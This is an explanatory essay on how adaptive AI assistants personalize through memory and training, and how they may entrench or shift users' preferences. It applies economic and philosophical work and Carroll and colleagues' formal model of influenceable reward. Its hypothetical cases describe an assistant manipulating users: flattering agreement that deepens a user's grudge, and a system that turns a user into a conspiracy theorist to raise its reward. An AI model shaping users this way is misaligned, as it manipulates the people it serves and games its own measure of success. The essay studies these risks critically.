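# Distinguishing legitimate personalization from preference shaping in adaptive assistants

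## What does it mean for an assistant to serve, entrench or shift a preference?

An adaptive assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that changes its behavior based on information about the individual user. Developers call this personalization. Much of it is mundane. For example, someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets meal plans without meat. But people also discuss quarrels, illnesses and career doubts with these systems, sometimes for months, and what they want may change in that time. Some of that change would have happened anyway, but the assistant may have caused some of it. The assistant's influence is called preference shaping, which means making a preference stronger, weaker or different, whether or not anyone intends it.

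Parents, schools and advertisers also shape preferences, and economists and philosophers argued about their influence long before chatbots existed. An assistant that adapts to one person adds a practical difficulty because it works from what that person seems to want, and the same reply may both satisfy a preference and strengthen or change it.

### How assistants adapt

Most personalization today relies on memory, which is information about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's 2026 account, *Dreaming*, describes the successor to that list, a background process that reviews past chats and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user without being asked. Claude writes its notes during the conversation and files them by topic.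 Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a user's projects, preferred communication style and "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude stores. This memory is on by default for individual accounts, but it excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) compares long-term memory to a filing cabinet: the developer keeps summaries or extracted facts outside the model and supplies them when the model writes a later reply. The underlying model does not change. Users can usually see what is stored. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Gemini began to offer a summary from which people can correct or erase items. Erasing an item removes its effect on the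 assistant, but any effect it has already had on the user may well remain.

An assistant can also start with a ready-made profile of the user. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had participants fill in a long survey about their personality, hobbies and life events. A language model turned the answers into a written persona, so that a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". For one group, this persona was added to the assistant's standing instructions. Google's consumer feature, Personal Intelligence, which users must switch on, instead draws on accounts such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that these archives far exceed what the model can read at once, so the system searches them for material that seems relevant to the request. If a user wants restaurants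 near a hotel, it also looks up the hotel booking and past restaurant reservations. Google has since extended the feature to its AI search, where users can now connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app, according to Stein (2026) in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*.

Developers can also train the model itself on one person's feedback. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ratings that people had given to chatbot replies two years earlier. Each training pair consists of a reply the person preferred and one they liked less. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to the original model. It also fits a short numerical code for each person, which goes in front of every prompt that person writes. The code mixes components shared by all users, with weights specific to each person. Part of the training uses a generic code instead, so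 that the model can also answer new users.

Current products seem to make little use of this method. Deployed assistants typically put information about the user into the prompt, as Kirk and colleagues note, and when companies train a model further, they mostly do it for groups of customers or fields of work, according to Sampson and Bogen. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that individuals supply little data, a model may learn accidental patterns in it, and computing costs are much higher than for a longer prompt. Google trains on prompts and responses from Gemini, but it does so to improve a model that everyone shares. The choice of method also affects what users can inspect, because they can read and delete a note such as "prefers short answers" but can't interpret a list of learned weights.

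### What counts as a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Suppose a user named Dana often quarrels with her sister. After a bad phone call, she asks her assistant to keep its answers short and warm, and it stores the request. She also prefers waiting for an apology to calling first, and when she needs to talk things over, she would rather call her brother than type to an assistant.

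A ranking may show in what people choose (revealed preference, in economics) or in what they say when asked (stated preference), and the two can disagree. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that both measures are imperfect, because people choose with limited time and knowledge, and their answers vary with the wording of the question. It also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn from behavior both what an agent prefers and how rationally it acts. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) warns that Gemini may find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infer that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays.

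Beliefs differ from preferences, though a change in one can lead to a change in the other. Dana's belief that her sister started the fight is about what happened, while her preference for waiting is about what she wants to happen. If she learned that her sister had been trying to reach her all week, she might call at once. She would then prefer calling to waiting, but the value behind her earlier preference, perhaps that whoever caused the hurt should make the first move, could be unchanged.

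Habits and moods are harder to separate from preferences, because they too show up in behavior. If Dana opens the app at midnight because she always does, that reveals little about how she ranks it against her brother. What she does when both are equally available is a fairer test. A mood may affect her rankings for an evening and then pass. Franklin and colleagues would count all of this as preference, which they define as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. This broad definition is useful because a good deal of online influence works on automatic responses, but it also implies that an assistant that cheered someone up after a bad day would have changed their preferences. The narrower definition, a ranking that outlasts the mood and does not merely repeat a routine, excludes such cases. The boundary between habit and preference remains unclear,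 however, because people who act in a certain way for long enough often come to prefer it.

Companies use the word "preference" even more loosely. OpenAI gives "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit preference, though it is a fact about a person from which the system guesses that they will want nearby restaurants.

### Wants, goals, commitments and values

Even in the narrow sense, a person has several kinds of preferences at once, and these may conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research in psychology, economics and sociology to arrange them in four layers. Short-term wants, such as comfort or relief, are nearest the surface. The second layer is practical goals, where people judge an action by how well it achieves an outcome and readily swap one means for another. The third is lasting commitments, which are tied to who a person takes themselves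 to be. The deepest is abstract values, such as security or benevolence, which change slowly.

On the evening of the quarrel, Dana wants comfort. She also aims to get through a family holiday without a scene, thinks of herself as someone who does not hold grudges, and values loyalty. A soothing reply comforts her but may make the holiday harder. Any claim that an assistant serves Dana's preferences well therefore needs to specify which preferences. The signals that assistants collect most easily, such as a thumbs-up right after a reply, probably reflect her immediate want better than her goal, self-image or values.

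People also have views about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who harbor racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. Some meta-preferences concern how a preference comes about. Dana might be glad if her brother talked her out of a grudge, but dismayed to find that an assistant had led her into one by agreeing with her for months. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Dana's faint wish to be more forgiving, for example, may deserve less weight than her settled wish for an apology.

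### Three effects of one adaptation

An assistant *serves* a preference when it helps a person get what they already rank higher. It *entrenches* a preference when it strengthens that preference or keeps it from changing, and it *shifts* a preference when it changes the person's ranking. Entrenching and shifting are both forms of preference shaping. Weakening a preference is also a form of shaping, whether or not a shift follows.

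To show that an assistant has entrenched or shifted a preference, we need a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed without its influence. Simply comparing preferences before and after can miss the assistant's influence or suggest influence that wasn't there. Suppose Dana, left to herself, would have cooled down and called her sister within two weeks. If she is still waiting after a month because of the assistant's replies, the assistant has entrenched her preference, even though an observer would see no change. Or suppose her brother had taken a job with night shifts, and she would have looked for another confidant anyway. Her preferences have then visibly changed, but the assistant may have had little to do with it.

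In the first weeks, the assistant remembers Dana's request and answers in a few kind sentences. This serves her preference about style because she asked for such answers. Over time, the assistant increasingly confirms that her sister is at fault, because a short reply has little room for the sister's side of the story and warmth toward Dana easily becomes agreement with her. Dana never asked for that. The replies directly affect her belief about who is at fault, but the surer she is that her sister is to blame, the more firmly she prefers waiting to calling. The assistant has therefore entrenched that preference. By the end of the third month, the assistant has also shifted a preference, because Dana used to prefer consulting her brother and now prefers consulting the assistant, since her brother tends to ask what she herself said first.

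One stored instruction led to all of this, and it still serves Dana in the third month, when the replies are as short and warm as she wanted. The shift does not require skilled persuasion. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, chiefly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Dana was never quite sure whom to confide in, turning to the assistant a few times could have been enough to shift her preference toward it.

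The usual quality checks would not catch this. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows stated preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Dana's assistant could do well on all three checks from the first week to the last, because each takes the user's preferences as given. Google does acknowledge a related fault, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision", where Gemini learns that a user likes coffee shops and builds a trip to Australia around them. Google describes this as the model relying too heavily on a personal detail where it isn't relevant. But a traveler who follows the itinerary also sees less of what might have competed with coffee shops, so the error could entrench the user's existing taste.

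### Influence and legitimacy

Serving, entrenching and shifting describe what an assistant causes, not whether it acts legitimately. Teaching is the clearest example of how shifting a preference can be legitimate. A good music teacher leaves a pupil wanting to hear things the pupil once found dull, and both may regard that as the point of the lessons. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that moral education should train desire through habit, and they observe that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, for tolerance or against smoking. Franklin and colleagues separate preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation, a term whose meaning philosophers dispute.

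The comparison with schools is limited because schools answer to parents, and often to voters, for what they instill, and pupils generally know that someone is trying to teach them. Dana, by contrast, asked only for a tone of voice. Precedents from education show that deliberate shaping can be acceptable, but they don't establish that a company's product may shape preferences incidentally.

Serving or entrenching a preference can also be good or bad. An assistant that promptly helps a gambler place another bet serves a preference, and may do harm. Entrenching can be just what a person wants, as when Dana asks the assistant to hold her to a resolution not to send angry messages at night. Her shift from her brother to the assistant could be good or bad too, even though she would end up with the same ranking of the two in either case. Perhaps he had grown tired of the subject and kept cutting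 her off, and on reflection she would say she had found a more patient listener. Or perhaps she drifted away from him because he sometimes disagreed with her and the assistant no longer did.

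## Whose judgment counts if the assistant can change what a person wants?

Asking Dana would not settle which of these happened. By the third month she prefers the assistant to her brother, so she will probably say it serves her well, and she will be right by her current standard. But the assistant helped replace the standard she had in the first week. Any company that measures success by user satisfaction has this problem if its product can change what satisfies its users.

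Dana's preference is endogenous, meaning it depends on the thing she is using it to judge. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares such a preference to a ruler that stretches or shrinks with the table it measures. He thinks economists kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker even proposed that everyone has the same unchanging preferences and that apparent differences in taste have other causes.

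### When tastes depend on what they judge

In *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953), John Harsanyi treated this problem as close to that of comparing two different people. Suppose someone's situation and tastes change together. If the old and new tastes both rank the new situation higher, it is easy to judge. If they disagree, an economist has to weigh the earlier person's satisfaction against the later person's. Their choices can't show how the two compare, because neither ever chooses with the other's tastes.

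Samuel Bowles extended the point to whole institutions in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). Markets, schools and workplaces distribute goods, but they also reward some habits and traits and discourage others, and people's values adjust over time. People who grew up under an institution may approve of it partly because it formed the standards they judge it by. Their approval is still evidence, but weaker evidence than the approval of someone whose standards came from elsewhere.

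In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster worries about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A person whose options shrink may stop wanting what is gone and then be perfectly content, so a measure of satisfaction would show no loss. This change happens without the person noticing, and Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's related view that people cannot correctly understand why they hold a preference if they were unaware of the process that caused it. If Dana's brother stopped answering in the evenings and she concluded that talking to him had never been much use, some of her satisfaction with the assistant would come from this kind of unnoticed change in what she wants.

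Philosophers usually call Elster's cases "adaptive preferences". Von Weizsäcker uses the phrase more broadly, for a general tendency to favor whatever one is used to, and draws a more hopeful lesson from it. In his sense, preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x would still prefer y once used to y. His example is a Berliner who would rather live in Paris and prefers it even more after moving there.

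The harder case is a person who prefers A when used to A, and B when used to B. Von Weizsäcker asks whether this person could get from A to B through a series of changes, each an improvement by the preferences the person holds at the time, and whether any such series leads back. If one leads from A to B but none leads back, B is in a certain sense better than A.

This only works if a series of improvements can never lead back to where it started, and adaptive preferences alone do not guarantee that. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three options, which fits Dana if we add a friend to her possible confidants. While she is used to her brother, she ranks the friend first, her brother second and the assistant last. Once used to the friend, she ranks the assistant first, then the friend, then her brother. Once used to the assistant, she ranks her brother first, then the assistant, then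 the friend. She would move from her brother to the friend, then to the assistant, and then back to her brother, approving of each change. Von Weizsäcker rules out such cycles with further assumptions, among them that preferences vary smoothly and that more of every good is always better. Those assumptions suit quantities of food or housing but not a choice of confidant, so a user's approval of each step does not prove progress.

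Even where there are no circles, a person may refuse to jump from A to B yet accept every small step along the way. Von Weizsäcker sees this as a route to progress, and credits entrepreneurs with launching products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards. His 2024 book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* continues this program, again letting preferences change while judging an economy by what individuals want. But his formal model covers only people whose own past consumption shapes their tastes. If a company's system picks the steps, and the company profits from where they lead, a series of small steps can take people somewhere they would have refused to go.

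### Preferences that the question helps to create

All of these arguments assume that a person has a definite ranking at any given moment. Experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, beginning in 1971, cast doubt on that. The researchers offered people pairs of bets with similar expected value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. They later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. A common explanation is that naming a price, which is a sum of money, draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between the bets draws attention to the odds. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while they answer, from whatever the question makes prominent.

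Franklin and colleagues similarly observe that people settle conflicts between their own values differently depending on their social surroundings and how someone presents the issue. An assistant that asks Dana "Do you want to talk it through now?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Who would you like to talk to?", and neither answer is necessarily the true one. This makes it harder to protect a user's original preferences from influence. On some matters the user may have had no preference before giving a first answer, and the assistant's own question may have prompted that answer.

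### Past and future desires

Suppose Dana did have clear preferences in the first week and has equally clear but different ones now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether the timing of a desire affects its authority. Imagine someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, regardless of how they might feel later, and who has since lost all interest in poetry. Most people would say the old ambition gives them no reason to write poems now. Yet most people also think it sensible to provide for desires they do not have yet, for instance by saving for old age. Parfit shows how hard it is to hold both views. If the past desire doesn't count because the person does not have it now, the same would seem to be true of future desires. And if future desires count because they belong to the same person, past ones do too.

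Parfit also points out that some desires are conditional, meaning they give us reasons to act only while we still have them. Somebody who plans to swim this afternoon has no reason to go if they no longer feel like it by then. The young poet's ambition was not conditional. Dana's request for short answers presumably is, and the assistant should drop it when she tires of it. Her wish to be someone who does not hold grudges may well be unconditional, since part of its point is to restrain her on days when she would like to hold one. A stored note saying "wants to forgive more easily" does not record which kind of wish it is.

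### A reward function that changes with the person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat this as a question about what an AI system should maximize. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. They then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Under that training, she ends up content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

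Researchers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ and the system takes an action aₜ. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state sₜ₊₁, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step from s to s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

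Carroll and colleagues add one variable, θ, which stands for the person's frame of mind. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process consists of

- a set S of states of the world,
- a set Θ of frames of mind that the person could come to have,
- a set A of actions,
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for every θ in Θ.

The transition function makes the next θ depend on the system's action, so the system can change the person as well as the world. The reward functions can be used to score any step under any θ, including one the person doesn't have at that step. We can therefore use Dana's first-week preferences to judge what the assistant tells her in the third month, even though those preferences will have changed by then.

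θ covers more than preferences. It includes beliefs and emotions, because current techniques for learning a reward function from human feedback can't reliably separate a taste from a mood or a false belief. If Dana learned that her sister had been trying to reach her, θ would change even though her values might not. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call this a change in her reward function. They argue, however, that anyone who models beliefs separately must still make value judgments, for example that a system may not raise its score by deceiving the person.

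The definition of influence uses as its baseline the course θ would take if the system always chose a do-nothing action. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of θ more or less likely than it would be under that baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so a system whose objective was to behave as randomly as possible would count as influencing people if its random behavior changed them.

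Each θ can be used on its own to score every step. If one policy scores best under every θ the person could reach, nobody has to decide whose judgment counts. Otherwise, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone must choose which θ, or which combination of them, the system should satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer cannot avoid the choice by treating θ as another fact about the world and writing one reward function for states and frames of mind together. They say this either leaves the question open or implicitly judges outcomes by the person's current frame of mind. The philosopher John Broome identified a related error in economists' work on endogenous preferences, which is to treat a cause of someone's preferences as if it were something they have preferences about. Months of agreeable replies may have caused Dana's present ranking of her confidants, but that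 does not mean she ever had a preference about receiving those replies.

### The conspiracy example

Bob has not yet seen any conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions as follows.

| Action | Score from natural Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
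|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Natural Bob and influenced Bob each apply their own scores to every step, whatever Bob's frame of mind at that step. Never showing the material is the best policy by natural Bob's scores, totaling 10H over H steps, while always showing it is the best policy by influenced Bob's scores, totaling 100H. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

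One appealing solution is to score each step by Bob's frame of mind at that step, because he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and write it as the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ). It is similar to training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time. Natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores each later one at +100. Constant exposure therefore totals 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing.

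| Horizon H | Always show | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

For any horizon above two, the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob's scores for ten exposures would total −1,000, but real-time reward counts only his score for the first.

A stronger initial objection would only delay the result. If Bob scored the first exposure at −10,000, influencing him would still give the higher total score from the 113th step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two frames of mind, no randomness and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

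A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his first score should reflect all the years that follow, and should grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his scores in return, natural Bob could lower his again, and the adjustments would never end. The model also already contains what the defender asks for, since natural Bob scores each later exposure at −100, but real-time reward leaves those scores out.

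The defender must also assume that a point from one version of Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. Another of the paper's examples shows why this assumption matters. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their natural state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in an altered state. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favors influence, even though the person prefers inaction in both states, because they score both options higher in the altered state. Similarly, if an assistant made Dana easier to please, her ratings would rise without showing that she liked what it had done.

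A two-step horizon would protect Bob, but shortening the horizon does not work in general. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 point each step after that. Influence is suboptimal for horizons of up to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen. A short horizon creates the incentive for clickbait, which brings a click immediately but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. A system's effective horizon can also be hard to determine. If a recommender picks each video by the predicted length of the whole session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can start to behave as if it had a much longer horizon.

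### How initial preferences can lock a person in

The problem arose because Bob did the scoring after the system had influenced him, so a natural remedy is to score every step using the person's initial frame of mind, θ₀. The system then gains nothing by changing Bob into someone who gives higher scores. If Bob starts in his natural state, the optimal policy is to leave him alone.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, he may object to the material, but the system still scores its actions by his initial preferences, θ₀, so its optimal action is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this entrenchment of his initial preferences *reward lock-in*. It can happen even if the system learned those preferences correctly.

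Their everyday example is a therapy chatbot. Developers learn a reward function from Charlie's preferences at a time when he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to score well on it over long conversations. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward function periodically may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie in the same frame of mind, he will express the same preferences again. For Dana, much would depend on whether the developers gathered her feedback in the week of the quarrel or a month later. Developers may also train on old feedback, as the PRISM-X researchers did with ratings that were two years old.

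An assistant that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even lead the person to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score every further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the optimal policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, and this would remain true however low his later scores were.

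### Eight answers compared

The paper compares eight objectives that differ in whose scores count. The table shows what a system would do under each one to Bob, starting in his natural state, and to Derek.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Show him the material (if H is above 2) | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Show him the material | Push him into poetry until the last step |
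| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, using only policies that do not influence them | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
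| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward has some intuitive support, because people often judge an experience better in hindsight, but it also places the fewest limits on how a system can influence them. Real-time reward includes natural Bob's objection to the first exposure. Final reward leaves it out, so that influence is optimal even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people compare replies after reading them and can end up preferring one that flatters or misleads them. The resemblance is loose, because the people who give feedback often judge conversations they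 took no part in, and developers combine many people's judgments.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the judge change as the person would have without the assistant. Dana's judge in the third month would be the Dana who had cooled down and called her sister. This is attractive when people would grow wiser on their own, but not everyone would. Derek would go on longing for poetry, so his natural self would still want the push. A user who would have grown more resentful without an assistant gets a resentful judge.

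The constrained version goes further and excludes any policy that changes the course of the person's preferences. In Bob's case, this leaves only inaction. It would also exclude an assistant that helped someone outgrow a prejudice sooner than they would have alone. Myopic reward has a different weakness. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material because he wants it now.

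Privileged reward raises the question of who picks the correct version of a person. Some philosophers would choose the person as they would be with full information and a calm mind. Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would have to be omniscient, so developers cannot collect feedback from one. Franklin and colleagues add that some people value calm, information and time to reflect more than others do, and that a person may feel their true preferences emerge in moments of strong emotion. Deciding what an idealized Dana would want therefore already relies on a meta-preference, either hers or the designer's.

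### At least as good as doing nothing

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with what they call unambiguous desirability. Write EU(π; θ) for the expected total score of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(do nothing; θ) for every θ in Θ.

The system may use a policy only if no version of the person (θ) would judge themselves worse off under it than if the system had never existed. Among these policies, it must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy is better according to some θ and at least as good according to all the others. The method never compares scores between versions of the person, because each θ ranks the policies and inaction by its own scores. In effect, it generalizes the easy case of variable tastes, in which the old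 and new tastes agree.

The paper illustrates this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to become either, and Taylor would then prefer that career to the other, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor either way therefore passes the test, even though it shapes Taylor's preferences, and the test doesn't determine which career to choose.

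Bob's case shows why the rule so often permits only inaction. By natural Bob's scores, every exposure replaces +10 with −100, a loss of 110. A single exposure makes the total worse than inaction, and no later benefit makes up for it, so the rule rejects exposure however much influenced Bob likes it. The rule rejects any policy that even one possible version of the person rates as worse than inaction. Inaction always passes because it cannot be worse than itself, and it will usually be the only policy that passes when people's possible selves disagree strongly.

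The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, because Θ contains every frame of mind that some policy could produce, including policies that nobody would choose. Suppose an assistant could, with months of effort, make Dana resent any mention of her brother. The rule would then forbid even a plain suggestion to call him, unless the resentful Dana would think the rest of the assistant's help made up for it. A less persuasive assistant could make the same suggestion. It seems odd to let preferences that only manipulation could create restrict honest help, but to remove them from Θ, a designer would first have to say which preferences those are, and the rule was meant to avoid that question.

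It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing for an assistant. If Dana asks whether she was right to hang up on her sister, silence is a response, and she may well read something into it. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the do-nothing option in their clickbait example, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that if only inaction passes, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. This seems right for a system that showed people conspiracy theories, but applied to tutors and therapists, it would rule out much of what people seek them out for.

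### The same numbers for corruption and education

Carroll and colleagues give a second example that has the same scores as Bob's case and differs from it only in its labels. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to the times when she is tired and does not want nudges. A nudge makes her energized for the next step, and inaction leaves her tired.

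Yet many people would side with natural Bob and with energized Diana. If these intuitions are correct, any general objective that uses only the states, scores and transitions must get at least one of the cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike. The same numbers would also fit a music teacher and a reluctant pupil. Real-time reward gets Diana to exercise but also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, while ParetoUD avoids this but doesn't get Diana to exercise. The paper does not insist that nudging Diana is right. She may have good reason to want to be left in peace, and a trainer that overrides her is being paternalistic.

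The obvious objection is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, and exercise does not depend on deceiving anyone. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer and can cancel. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that including such facts would separate the cases, but reply that nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, and that scores learned from real people could easily be the same in cases that call for opposite treatment. Both points can be true because the missing facts are mostly about how the change happens, and the person's scores before and after it do not contain them.

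One option is to let people score changes in their own preferences. The present formalism's reward functions evaluate what the system does and what happens in the world, but they can't directly evaluate a move from one θ to another. Dana therefore can't use them to express that she would accept a change of heart from her brother's arguments but not from months of flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences. Von Weizsäcker objects to similar theories in economics because they usually treat meta-preferences as fixed, which brings back the assumption of fixed preferences one level up. This objection has some force for assistants, since one that can change whom Dana wants to confide in may also be able to change what she thinks of being influenced.

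## When is a nudge in the interest of the person nudged?

Economists and lawyers had already met a milder form of this difficulty in the debate over nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers could help people choose better without forcing them. They called the setting in which people choose "choice architecture". A nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably alters what people choose without forbidding options or much changing their incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Displaying fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, but a tax on cake is not, because it works by changing incentives.

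Thaler and Sunstein thought some influence of this kind was unavoidable. If cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, the manager can't just give them what they would have chosen on their own, because some food has to go at the front. Developers of an assistant are in a similar position. Its answers have to be some length, and when Dana brings up her sister, the assistant either suggests talking to her brother or doesn't.

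### Before, after, or with full information

The manager still needs a reason to favor the fruit. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves", so that designers do not impose their own idea of a good life. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, asks which of a person's judgments this means. It could be their judgment before the nudge affects them, their judgment afterwards, or the judgment they would make if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without bias.

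Often these judgments agree. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Edna always meant to join her university's pension plan but joined only when the university made enrollment the default. Both had a clear preference, and the nudge helped them act on it. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which picks a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

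He treats acknowledged problems of self-control in much the same way. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. Graphic pictures on cigarette packs upset him so much that he finally quits. Ted already wanted to quit before he saw the pictures and is glad afterwards that he did, even though he also wanted each cigarette when he lit it.

Mary has no such prior view. She would prefer whichever health plan was her default, whether a cheap one with limited coverage or an expensive one with fuller coverage. Thomas, who is seriously ill, can't decide whether to have an operation. He will agree to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuse if the doctor stresses what he could lose by agreeing.

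In these cases the designer can no longer use the standard to decide what to do. Before the choice, Mary favors neither plan, and afterwards she approves of whichever one she got, because the default helped form her preference. A broker who made the expensive plan the default to earn a commission could truthfully say that Mary was better off as judged by herself. A nudge can also reverse a clear preference. Jonathan liked making phone calls while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Whether the warnings made him better off by his own judgment depends on whether we use his judgment from before or after them.

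Sunstein accepts that the standard does not give a single answer when a nudge forms the preference. He argues that it still rules some answers out, since a nudge toward salad fails the standard if the customer dislikes the salad. To choose among the rest, he would study people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people select when they must make an active choice. But ruling out unwelcome results gives people little protection if the designer can also change what they welcome. Sunstein himself recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

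### Sugden's criticism

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, whose *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) argues that the standard has two meanings and that *Nudge* switches between them. On one reading, a person's judgment is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This covers many cases, but it lets an expert overrule the person. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes throughout that he is eating sensibly. The expert may be right that Bill is mistaken, but that is the expert's judgment rather than Bill's.

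On the other reading, the standard covers only people who admit that they fail to do what they think best. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were eating too fast, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted this nudge, but doubts that such cases are common. He drafts eight explanations that an overweight cafeteria customer might give for choosing cake over fruit. In only one does she admit that she couldn't resist. In others, she says that her friends eat just as much sugar, that expert advice keeps changing, or that her fat grandparents lived to an old age.

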